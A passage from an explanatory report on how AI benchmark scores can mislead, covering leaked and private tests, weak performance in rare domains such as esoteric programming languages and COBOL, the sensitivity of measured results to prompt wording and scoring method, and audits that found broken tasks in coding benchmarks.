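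MMBench-Live updates a test of questions about pictures. An automated system collects recent images, writes questions about them and checks the answers. Each update takes one to two hours and costs about $30. Liu and colleagues found that 96% of the answers in a manual check were correct, and that models showed weaker signs of memorisation than on the original benchmark. They describe the model rankings as stable, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between the old and new versions. But they compared only six models, and swapping first place with second, third with fourth, and fifth with sixth would give the same correlation. Results on individual tasks agreed less well than overall scores, with a correlation of 0.52.

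Private tests can leak too, because testing a closed model means sending the questions to its developer. The GSM1k team assumed that developers don't usually train on such questions, but still kept a few problems back in case of a leak. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty questions like those in SWE-bench Verified. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) propose a compromise in which an independent body keeps the questions secret and replaces them regularly, but publishes how it writes and checks them. They expect this to become more expensive as models improve, because fewer experts will be able to write questions that are hard enough.

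A user's own work can serve as a cheaper held-out test. The bookkeeper's invoices from the first section have probably never been online with the right accounts filled in, so no model could have learned the answers. The bookkeeper can reuse them to test later models, as long as they aren't given to a company that trains on its customers' conversations.

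## How rare tasks and domains escape benchmark averages

A benchmark score is an average over the benchmark's mixture of tasks, even when no questions have leaked and the answer key has no errors. Someone whose work involves a different mixture will see a different success rate. The difference can be large for an underrepresented domain, which is a subject, language or version of a task that is rare in the training data, in benchmarks, or in both.

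A model is probably worse at domains that are rare in its training data, because it has had little to learn from. If a domain is rare in benchmarks, the score barely changes however badly the model does there. Anyone can look up a model's weakness at something that benchmarks test heavily, but people may underestimate a model that is strong at something no benchmark tests. They are most likely to greatly overestimate a model in domains that are rare in both training data and benchmarks.

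### How an average hides a weak domain

Suppose that 90% of a benchmark's items come from common domains, where a model succeeds 95% of the time, and 10% come from a rare domain, where it succeeds 40% of the time. The model's score is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 40 = 89.5%. A user who does half their work in the rare domain would see a success rate of 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 40 = 67.5%. The score is accurate for the benchmark's mix of items, but it is 22 points too high as a forecast for this user.

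If the rare domain makes up a share w of the benchmark and a share u of the user's work, and the model's success rates are a in common domains and r in the rare one, then

score − user's success rate = (u − w)(a − r).

In the example, the error is 0.4 × 55 = 22 points, all of which is part of the transfer gap from the first section. The error is zero if the user's work has the same mix of tasks as the benchmark, or if the model is equally good at everything.

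The average can also rank two models in the wrong order for this user. A second model that succeeds 90% of the time in common domains and 80% in the rare one scores 89.0%, half a point below the first. But its success rate for this user is 85%, which is 17.5 points higher than the first model's. Developers who care mainly about the score have little reason to fix the weakness. Raising the first model's success rate in the rare domain from 40% to 60% would raise this user's success rate by 10 points but the benchmark score by only 2.

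A separate score for each domain would help if the benchmark has enough items in each. With only ten items from a rare domain, a model with a true success rate of 40% could easily score anywhere from about 10% to 70%.

### Changing the rules and keeping the logic

Researchers test whether rarity itself makes a model worse by comparing a common version of a task with a rare one that needs the same reasoning. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this for 11 tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?* and called the rare versions counterfactual. One was addition in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. In base 9, 27 plus 62 is 100, because 7 and 2 make nine, written as 0 with 1 carried, and 2, 6 and the carried 1 make nine again. Other tasks involved a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and chords on a guitar with retuned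 strings.

A model might fail such a task only because it misread the new rule, so the researchers also asked an easier question that depended on the rule, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 all did substantially worse on the counterfactual versions, and in arithmetic they sometimes fell from near-perfect to near zero. They still beat guessing on most tasks. Models that were better at the usual versions also tended to be better at the counterfactual ones, so ordinary benchmark scores gave some indication of how well a model would do on them.

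Wu and colleagues concede that the versions may differ in difficulty. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average than in base 10, and base 11 needs an extra digit symbol. But the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, even though by the same reasoning base 8 should be harder than base 9 and base 16 harder than base 11. Familiarity can explain this pattern, but this kind of difficulty can't.

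McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted such effects in *Embers of Autoregression*. They reasoned that a system trained to predict the next word of internet text should do better on tasks that people often write about. They tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the table gives some of GPT-4's results. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet.

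| Common version | Success (%) | Rare version | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher with a shift of 3 | 76 | Decode a cipher with a shift of 2 | 2 |
| Join the first letters of some words | 76 | Join their second letters | 3 |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80 | Sort them in reverse | 32 |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33 | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0 |

The common calculation in the last row converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Results from sorting numbers support the idea that frequency affects how well GPT-4 sorts words. McCoy and colleagues estimate that web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82% of the time in ascending order and 80% in descending order. But frequency doesn't explain everything. In shift ciphers, a shift of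 13 is by far the most common in web text, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3.

GPT-4 also did worse when the answer was rare. With a shift of 13, it decoded 51% of messages that were likely English sentences and 13% of those that were unlikely sequences of words. Some of its errors were fluent sentences that would look right to anyone who couldn't decode the message. For example, with a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

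These results are out of date. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1-preview joined first letters correctly 100% of the time and second letters 99.9% of the time. It also scored similarly on the common and rare versions of the other tasks.

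Scores near 100% can hide differences between common and rare tasks, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was clearly better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. When the sentences were less likely, it decoded the common cipher better than the rare one. It also used far more tokens on the rare versions of the cipher and letter-joining tasks, even where it was equally accurate. A rare task can therefore take longer and cost the user more even when the model makes no more errors on it.

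### Obscure programming languages

Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, made a similar comparison with newer models and real programming problems. They wrote 80 problems, from adding two numbers to classical algorithms, and asked models to solve them in five languages invented as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and a Befunge-98 program is a grid that the computer can read in several directions. Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks, Shakespeare programs look like plays, and Unlambda is a notation for combining functions. On GitHub, 684,596 projects are labelled Python, 2,028 Brainfuck and 11 Shakespeare.

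The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the obscure languages, the highest score among the five models was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4 on Befunge-98, and many scores were zero. Every problem they solved there came from the easiest quarter. The prompts included each language's documentation, and adding three solved examples raised success by less than one point on average.

The algorithms are the same, so the models could clearly work out how to solve the problems. It is less clear that scarce training data explains the failures, since these languages are difficult by design. Sharma and Chopra reply that models have won medals at mathematical olympiads and found new results in mathematics, so difficulty alone shouldn't reduce their scores to single digits. But Brainfuck is difficult in a different way, because the programmer has to track a position in memory through thousands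 of symbols, and one mistake ruins the program.

The project counts also don't show whether scarce training data explains the scores. Whitespace has 125 projects and Befunge-98 has 86, yet GPT-5.4 did best on Befunge-98 and solved nothing in Whitespace. As the paper acknowledges, a proper test would need an invented language of fixed complexity and models trained on different amounts of it.

In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) repeated the test a few months later under better conditions. They dropped Unlambda because its programs ran too slowly. The models could now create files, run programs without limit and keep their work from one problem to the next, and they had three chances to submit each solution. The table compares the results with the same models' published scores on SWE-bench Verified, the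 benchmark of Python bugs from the previous section.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Four obscure languages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (highest reasoning setting) | 78.2 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8 | 11.3 |

GPT-5.4 went from failing almost all of the problems to solving almost all of them, so the first result severely underestimated what it could do with ordinary programming tools. The change was largest for Whitespace, where its score rose from 0% to 100%, so it could evidently program in the language despite scarce training data.

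The strongest models often wrote Python programs to generate code in obscure languages such as Brainfuck and Befunge-98, instead of writing the code directly. On one problem, Opus first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand and failed. It then wrote a Python program that produced 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed all the tests. When the researchers forbade this method, Opus fell from 64 solved Brainfuck problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. Both models were still poor at writing Brainfuck directly, but that shouldn't matter to a customer who just wants a working program.

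The table also shows how little a common benchmark may reveal about a rare domain. The six models' scores span 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 88.4 points on the obscure languages. Someone choosing between Opus and Kimi by their SWE-bench Verified scores would expect a gap of about 3 points, but on the obscure languages the gap is more than 75. The models ran in different software, which might have favoured some of them, but Opus and GPT-5.4 did about as well as before on Brainfuck and Befunge-98 when the researchers moved them to the software Kimi had used.

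### Human languages and old business software

Many people need answers in a language other than English. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave results for the MMLU exam questions in English and 26 other languages. GPT-4 scored 85.5% in English, 84.1% in Italian and 62.0% in Telugu, which more than 80 million people speak. Software had translated the questions, so bad translations may explain some of the drop. Even so, a Telugu-speaking student who relied on the English score could have overestimated GPT-4's accuracy in Telugu by more than 20 points. GPT-4 is long out of date, and the size of the gap is weak evidence about current models.

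General benchmarks include few tasks involving old business software. SWE-bench Verified, for example, contains only Python projects. OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages*, an announcement from October 2026, explains that models have less code and documentation to learn from in COBOL, Fortran and Visual Basic than in Python or JavaScript. Yet COBOL supports more than 40% of online banking systems. The Japanese version, OpenAI's *学習リソースの少ないプログラミング言語におけるコーディング能力の向上* (2026), adds that COBOL supports 95% of cash-machine transactions, and that weather forecasters and nuclear safety analysts use Fortran.

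Developers and business customers had told OpenAI that coding models often struggled with these languages. The company responded with two tests. In MultiLangBench, a model has to build a database program from scratch in each of 20 programming languages, and the program must be compatible with SQLite, a widely used database. In the other test, the model has to translate COBOL programs into another language without changing what they do.

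Daws (2026), in *OpenAI reports 87.4% MultiLangBench pass rate for GPT-6 Astra*, reported that GPT-6 Astra passed an average of 87.4% of the checks in MultiLangBench. That is a strong result for building a whole database in languages that earlier models handled poorly. But a model that passed 90% of the checks in nineteen languages and 38% in the twentieth would have the same average. A bank choosing a model for COBOL work therefore needs its pass rate in COBOL.

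The bank can't treat the share of checks passed as the share of databases that work, because a database that fails one check in eight may be unfit for use. SQLite is also public and thoroughly documented, whereas old systems, according to OpenAI, are hard to maintain because their documentation is incomplete, the original programmers have left, and some business rules exist only in the code. The translation test is still closer to maintaining such systems than MultiLangBench is.

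### Whether the gaps still matter

Reasoning and tools have narrowed the gaps. The letter-joining task that GPT-4 failed in 2023 was trivial for o1 a year later, and GPT-5.4 learned to write working Brainfuck within a session. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. Anyone who still cites GPT-4's failure in base 9 as a limit of language models greatly underestimates what they can do.

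That progress is uneven, though. It depends on the model, and the ones that did badly on the obscure languages were current products in early 2026. It also depends on the tools around the model, since the same GPT-5.4 scored close to zero without them. Developers also have more reason to improve some rare domains than others. Banks pay for COBOL, so OpenAI built tests for it. A small charity that works in a language with few speakers may wait longer for better models, and it can't tell from a general score whether they have improved in that language.

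People also do worse on unfamiliar versions of a task. Few adults can add in base 9 without slowing down, and most programmers would struggle with Brainfuck. Wu and colleagues answer that people can usually manage an unfamiliar version given enough time, though they didn't test any people. Their answer was stronger in 2023, because reasoning models now also improve with more time.

The objection is a good argument against the claim that a drop on rare versions proves a model can't reason. It is less useful for estimating a model's success rate, because a 40% success rate is the same whatever a person would score. If the choice is between a model and an employee, the fair comparison is with the employee who does the job. A COBOL programmer, for example, has practised COBOL for years, so the COBOL version of a task is the familiar one for that person.

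Different tasks were also hard for models than for people. A person who can decode a cipher with a shift of 3 can decode one with a shift of 2, which takes less counting. GPT-4 decoded the shift-3 cipher 76% of the time and the shift-2 cipher 2% of the time. A supervisor who had checked its work on the shift-3 cipher would have had no reason to expect this, because people tend to assume that what is hard for them is also hard for a model.

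### Missing skill or missing practice

A model that fails at a rare task may lack a skill the task requires, or it may have the skill but lack practice at using it in that form. A user can make up for missing practice with documentation, examples or tools, but a missing skill usually calls for a different model.

One way to tell them apart is to test the parts of the task separately. The models that solved all 80 problems in Python knew the necessary algorithms, so whatever they lacked was specific to the obscure languages. Another is to give the model some of what practice would have provided and see how much its success rate rises. In base 9, giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed its gap with base 10, but the improvement levelled off well before the gap closed. This suggests that GPT-4 lacked more than familiarity with the format.

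Examples help more when the model can reuse something it knows well. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025) reports that models given documentation and a few examples could write some correct programs in four other obscure languages, though far fewer than in common languages. In Pyth, one of the four, examples raised the success rate from 16.7% to 30.8%. Sharma and Chopra attribute this to Pyth's close resemblance to Python. They think examples helped so little in their own test because Brainfuck and the other languages they tested resemble nothing that models know well.

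Sharma and colleagues ran the most informative experiment of this kind on three of the weaker models. They first gave the models written advice based on what the strongest models had done, such as writing a Python program to generate the Brainfuck code. Then they added Python code for routine steps, such as reserving memory cells and printing numbers, but no solutions. The table shows how many of the 80 Brainfuck problems each model solved.

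| Model | Without help | With written advice | With advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Advice alone barely helped, so a missing idea wasn't why Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini failed. With the helper code they could complete most of the work, which means they could already combine the pieces into a solution but couldn't build reliable pieces in an unfamiliar language. The experiment can't show whether they would have learned to do so with practice, because the helper code supplied the pieces. Haiku couldn't use the pieces even when it had them, which looks much more like a missing skill.

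A company can run the same comparison on its own rare domain, such as an in-house configuration language. It can test a model on a sample of tasks, first with the manual alone and then with working routines written by its engineers. If the success rate jumps, as Sonnet's did, writing more routines is probably worth the engineers' time. If it stays very low, as Haiku's did, the company should try a stronger model before it puts more work into the weak one.

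## How the wording of a prompt changes the measured result

Adding a single sentence to a prompt can sometimes bring out ability that a plain test misses, just as helper code can. In November 2023 Gregory Kamradt tested whether Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model that could take in about 500 pages at once, could find one sentence in a long document. Kamradt filled the prompt with Paul Graham's essays about startups, inserted a sentence that recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, and asked for the most fun thing to do in San Francisco. Claude often replied that the essays didn't give an answer. When Anthropic ran the same test, Claude succeeded 27% of the time.

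Anthropic's *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* reports that the score rose to 98% when the company started Claude's reply with the words "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:". Claude could evidently find the sentence all along. Anthropic had trained it not to make claims that a document doesn't support, and thinks this training made Claude reluctant to rely on a sentence that looked out of place. When the question concerned something Graham had actually written, Claude answered correctly with the original prompt, wherever the passage appeared.

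Both scores are accurate for the prompts that produced them. The 27% score was far too low as an estimate of Claude 2.1's capability. It was a fair estimate of reliability only for questions about planted sentences, which hardly anyone asks. A lawyer who took 27% as the chance that the model would find a clause in a long contract would have greatly underestimated that chance.

Prompt sensitivity is the change in a model's measured performance when someone words or formats the same request differently. (Tools and computing effort also affect what a model can do, but they involve more than a change to the request.)

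### What varies, and what it affects

Even an extra space in a prompt slightly changes the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens. This has no visible effect when the model strongly favours one answer, but it can change the answer when two are almost equally likely.

Rewording a prompt can also change the form of an answer without changing its content. One wording may lead a model to reply "B", and another may lead it to write out the text of option B. A scoring program that accepts only the letter will mark the second reply wrong.

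In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of change to a prompt. They asked Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models multiple-choice questions, some about facts and some about opinions and values. For each question and each kind of change, they calculated the share of prompts that produced the model's most common answer.

| Change to the prompt | Factual questions (%) | Opinion questions (%) |
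|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| Logically equivalent instructions | 94.3 | 92.8 |
| Spelling mistakes | 93.8 | 91.7 |
| Paraphrase | 93.8 | 88.8 |
| Different option labels | 82.7 | 77.1 |
| Layout | 87.3 | 74.3 |
| Order of options | 48.5 | 32.8 |

The last row may overstate the inconsistency. Kamal and colleagues say they converted substituted labels back to the original letters, but they don't say whether they did the same when they shuffled the options. If they recorded only the letter, a model that always chose the same answer would look inconsistent, because shuffling can change that answer's letter.

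Accuracy is a more reliable measure of the effect of option order, and it can fall sharply. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested a small version of MedGemma, Google's medical model, on 4,183 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Shifting the options by one or two places lowered accuracy by up to 27.4 percentage points. In one case the right answer moved from B to A, and MedGemma still answered B. Worked examples, which often help a model, also lowered accuracy. It was 47.6% when MedGemma answered directly, 41.9% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and 35.7% when the prompt included three worked examples.

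Developers advise customers on these choices. Willison (2024) quotes Anthropic's documentation as saying that putting the question after a long document instead of before it can improve answers by up to 30% in tests. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends giving Claude a role in its standing instructions and adds that a single sentence makes a difference.

*EduArt* (2026), an art history test with several question formats, found that models scoring over 94% on multiple-choice questions could score below 25% when they had to fill in missing text themselves. Recognising an answer and producing one are different tasks, so this drop isn't prompt sensitivity.

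### The early measurements

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as colons, spaces and capital letters. In one task, a small version of Llama 2 had to say which of four types of stereotype a passage contained. It scored 4.3% when the words "passage" and "answer" had colons after them and 82.6% when they didn't. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the lower score did not measure what the model knew.

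Gaps that large were rare. Across 53 tasks, the median difference between the best and worst of ten formats was 7.5 points. For GPT-3.5, with 320 formats, the median difference was 6.4 points, a quarter of the tasks had a difference of at least 14.8, and the largest was 56. A format that suited one model didn't necessarily suit another. When either the 13-billion-weight or the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 beat the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would win by at least two points in a different format.

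In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks, most of them with well over a hundred paraphrased instructions, and collected about 6.5 million answers. Small edits to the prompt had large effects. GPT-3.5 correctly identified the longer of two words 4% of the time when the words appeared without quotation marks, and 70% of the time with them. On a rhyming task, a small Falcon model scored 74% with its best instruction but averaged 17% across all the instructions.

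These models are long out of date, but the two papers also proposed better ways to report results, and those still apply.

### The mean, the range and the best prompt

Suppose a tester tries k wordings of the same task and the model's accuracy with wording i is aᵢ. Then

mean = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₖ) / k,

range = highest aᵢ − lowest aᵢ,

best-prompt score = highest aᵢ.

If five wordings of a prompt score 62%, 66%, 70%, 71% and 76%, the mean is 69% and the range is 14 points. A developer who reports only the best score gives a result 7 points above the mean. This is a form of selective reporting, though the developer may simply have worked hard on the prompt.

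Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right score to report depends on who needs it. The mean score suits a developer describing a new model to the public. The best-prompt score suits a company that will put every request into one fixed template and can search for a good one, as long as it retests the chosen template on new questions.

Someone whose prompt is no better or worse than a random choice from the five wordings should expect a score of about 69%. The standard deviation is about 5 points, so 64% or 74% would not be unusual. A person who words each request afresh will average close to 69% over time. But if a company uses a fixed template and happened to choose the wording that scores 62%, it will keep getting 62% until someone changes the template.

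Rewording a failed request may be worthwhile even when the original wording works well on average. Sadrieh (2026) tested four models in the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* and attributed 54% of the variability on individual examples to how particular wordings interacted with particular examples. The best wording for one example can therefore be poor for the next, and a single template was rarely best throughout.

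The mean of 69% may still be too high for a user who types in a hurry. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied several kinds of change to six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the largest drop in score that each kind caused. For changes to individual words, such as typos and misplaced spaces, these drops averaged 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5. For paraphrases, they averaged 0.4 and 5.7 points. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it may do better in ordinary use. The researchers suspect that their paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote, made some questions easier by tidying the language. Testers who average over neat paraphrases could therefore miss the drop in scores that careless typing causes.

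### Whether the scoring is to blame

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and scored the answers in two ways.

The conventional method for multiple-choice questions was likelihood scoring, in which software counts the listed option with the highest probability as the model's choice, without the model writing an answer. This can be unreliable when the template leads the model to begin its answer with something other than a listed option, because the options' probabilities are then a poor guide to what it would have written. For open questions, a program extracted the answer and compared it with the key. The alternative in both cases was an AI judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which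 received the question, the correct answer and the model's full response, and decided whether the response was right.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Google's Gemma-2 scored between 25% and 90% under likelihood scoring, depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with half a point under the AI judge, where the mean score was 90%. The ranking of the models also varied less between templates with the AI judge. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates for the same four open models, where 1 means that the order is the same under every template.

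| Benchmark | Likelihood scoring | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Hua and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.90 with the judge for GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. That figure includes three commercial models, which widen the spread of ability and so make the ranking easier to preserve. Among the four open models, the ranking still depended a good deal on the template.

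A conventional program can score answers as fairly as an AI judge. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, the program could recognise when two differently written expressions were equal, and it gave a rank correlation of 0.96, the same as the AI judge.

By this argument, the ranges that Sclar and colleagues and Mizrahi and colleagues reported probably overstate how much the models' answers changed in substance. Sclar and colleagues used likelihood scoring and a program that checked whether the response began with the expected answer, and Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match on many of their tasks. Strict scoring is sometimes what a user needs, though. If the bookkeeper's software accepts only an account number, it will reject a reply that names the right account in a sentence, even if any human reader would accept it.

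### Stable scores and unstable answers

For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues also had people judge one model's responses to 50 questions under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the responses were either all right or all wrong. The researchers present this as evidence of stability, but on the other 27%, whether the model was right depended on the template. On GPQA Diamond, this was true of 48% of the questions.

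A benchmark score can hide changes in individual answers because they cancel out. If a new wording makes five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right on a hundred-question test, the score stays the same although ten results have changed. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) found this pattern in four models that answer questions about images of tissue samples. Paraphrasing had no detectable effect on accuracy but changed between 8% and 23% of the answers.

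Romanou and colleagues measure these changes by dividing the variance of a model's results into two parts. One part comes from some questions being consistently harder than others, and the other from the model getting the same question right under one wording and wrong under another. Suppose a model gets 90% of the questions right under every wording and the other 10% right under half of the wordings. Its accuracy is 95%, so the total variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The part due to wording is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 53% of the total.

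The paper found that wording can account for up to half of a model's variance, but this is less alarming than it sounds because a very accurate model can reach that share while having trouble with only one question in ten. The researchers ran each prompt once, so the share they attribute to wording also includes any variation that would have occurred without changing it. For someone choosing a model, the more important result is that a single kind of change to the prompt altered the models' ranking in 63% of cases.

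The healthcare studies of 2026 mostly concern individual answers, which are what a patient gets. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked about the treatment in a positive form, such as whether it works, and a negative form, such as whether it doesn't work. An AI judge classified each answer by its conclusion about the evidence. Answers to the two forms agreed 72.0% of the time, but when the researchers asked the positive question twice, the answers still agreed only 76.2% of the time. Framing therefore accounted for only about 4 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement. The effect of framing was larger in longer conversations in which the user kept pressing one view.

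A paraphrase should keep the original meaning, and "How ineffective is this treatment?" arguably doesn't, because it assumes that the treatment works badly. So Yun and colleagues were partly measuring how far models go along with a user's assumptions. That tendency is a danger to patients, but finding it doesn't contradict the results of Hua and colleagues, who kept the content of each question fixed.

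Sadanandan and Behzadan's results are a more direct challenge, because MedGemma's accuracy itself fell when the answer options changed position. Part of its poor performance came from the scoring method. When the researchers read the probabilities of the four letters instead of extracting a letter from the written answer, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 51.8%, and MedGemma's preference for certain positions almost disappeared. This method, likelihood scoring, made Gemma-2 look erratic but was the steadier of the two here, so no scoring method is reliable for every model and template.

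*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) is much weaker evidence. It tested older models, such as GPT-3.5, on 100 questions and reports that accuracy fell from 98–99% to 94–95% when the sentence structure changed.

Stronger models seem less affected by how a prompt is worded. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 each gave almost the same answers to differently worded prompts about medical images, with agreement of 0.96 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Strong models were also consistent in another of the paper's tests, but Janus-Pro, a weaker open model, reached only 0.05. The figures from the two tests aren't directly comparable. *PSF-Med* (2026) found that paraphrases changed about a fifth of the answers of two small commercial models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. That test used the 500 questions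 on which models had changed their answers most often, so the rate on ordinary questions is probably lower.

### Why the best prompt keeps changing

In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared 20 prompts on three small open models, using arithmetic problems and exam questions. They repeated the comparison on five random samples of questions. Even with 200 questions in each sample, no prompt ranked first in more than three of the five.

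If all 20 prompts were equally good, chance alone would determine which scored highest each time, as it does among equally able versions of a model, so this result need not be another sign that models are inconsistent. The study is about how many questions a tester needs. If the five wordings in the earlier example all had a true success rate of 69%, and a tester tried each on a different set of 100 questions, the scores would still have a standard deviation of 4.6 points. The gap between the highest and lowest scores would average about 11 points, close to the 14 in the example. With 1,000 questions per wording, the average gap would be about 3 points.

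Du and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt with the highest value of

mean score − standard deviation / √(number of samples),

which penalises prompts whose results jump around. In one case this raised accuracy on new samples from 22.8% to 31.2%. Elsewhere it often made no difference, and it sometimes did slightly worse than simply choosing the highest mean.

### AI judges are sensitive to wording too

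An AI judge is a language model with a prompt. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same judging tasks in five wordings that human raters considered largely equivalent. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level), was 0.89 when the judges received the same prompt five times. When the wording varied, it averaged 0.40 according to the paper's table but 0.24 according to its text. People who followed the same varied instructions reached 0.80.

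The effect of wording depended on what was being judged. Agreement, measured by kappa, averaged 0.69 for whether an answer was faithful to the evidence supplied, 0.47 for whether it was correct, and 0.26 for the general quality of a conversation. Changing the judging prompt could also change which model ranked first. When judges graded four models on factual questions, rewording the prompt changed a model's rank 43% of the time, but in one test of conversation the ranking never changed.

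These results don't refute Hua and colleagues, whose judge had an easier task. It only had to decide whether a response matched a known answer. The human raters closely agreed with it, and a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave almost identical scores. Subasic and colleagues' judges of correctness also saw a reference answer, but they gave marks from 1 to 5, so a 4 in place of a 5 counted as a disagreement. However, Hua and colleagues used essentially one judging prompt, so they didn't test whether other wordings would have given the same scores. That is probably a small worry for questions with a definite answer, but when judges mark helpfulness or style, a single judging prompt is a weak basis for saying that one model is better than another.

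Averages also hide this instability. None of the five wordings produced marks that matched human ratings much better than the others did, and the best beat the standard one by at most 0.02 in correlation. Averaging the marks from all five wordings helped more, raising the correlation with human ratings on three datasets from 0.42–0.49 to 0.54–0.55.

### What it costs to test several wordings

Testing five wordings on every question uses five times as many tokens as testing one. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) estimates that an AI judge adds about 60% to the number of tokens, so five wordings with a judge use about eight times as many tokens as one wording without a judge. If five judges with differently worded prompts mark every response, the total rises to about 20 times. Subasic and colleagues trained a small model to predict when one judgement would be enough, which cut the average from five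 judgements per response to about two.

Estimating the mean across wordings doesn't have to cost more than testing a single wording, however. A tester can pick one of the wordings at random for each question, as Mizrahi and colleagues did to save money on OpenAI's models. They repeated the process 20 times, but a single pass gives a fair estimate. With 1,000 questions and a true mean of 69%, the estimate will usually be within 3 points of the mean, about as precise as a test of one wording.

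Measuring the range across wordings costs more than testing one wording, because each wording needs enough questions of its own. Sclar and colleagues reduced the cost with a search that mostly tests the formats that look best or worst so far. For GPT-3.5, they needed 40,000 answers per task instead of 320,000, at a cost of less than $10. Testers should also report how many wordings they tried, because the range tends to grow as they try more. Sclar and colleagues expected that going from ten formats to 20 would widen it by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks.

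Some benchmarks now test each task with several prompts. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a collection of tests in Italian, does this and reports the average and maximum scores across those prompts, as Mizrahi and colleagues proposed.

Averaging scores over several wordings removes the 7 points that a lucky or carefully chosen prompt adds in the example, and makes comparing two similar models fairer. It does not correct for leaked questions or rare domains, since the underlying questions stay the same. It can also underrate a capable model. Five paraphrases of Kamradt's question would probably all have given Claude 2.1 a low score, because the model did better when given the opening of an answer, which no rewording of the question would have supplied.

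## Why language models are also underrated

A badly chosen prompt is only one reason people underestimate a model. A test may mark right answers wrong or run the model in software that limits what it can do. People may also judge by an older or weaker version, or remember a model's oddest mistakes better than its successes.

### Tests that reject right answers

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified because of leaked answers and faulty tests, and recommended a newer programming benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Its tasks also come from real software projects and have hidden tests, but a model has to add a feature without breaking anything that already works. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

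In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious based on their instructions, their tests and some models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways. In one, AI agents with access to each project's code ran the tests, studied the failed attempts and checked whether nearby files clarified vague instructions, and a researcher then made the final decision. In the other, five experienced software engineers examined every flagged task.

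The first review judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the second judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation without naming a replacement.

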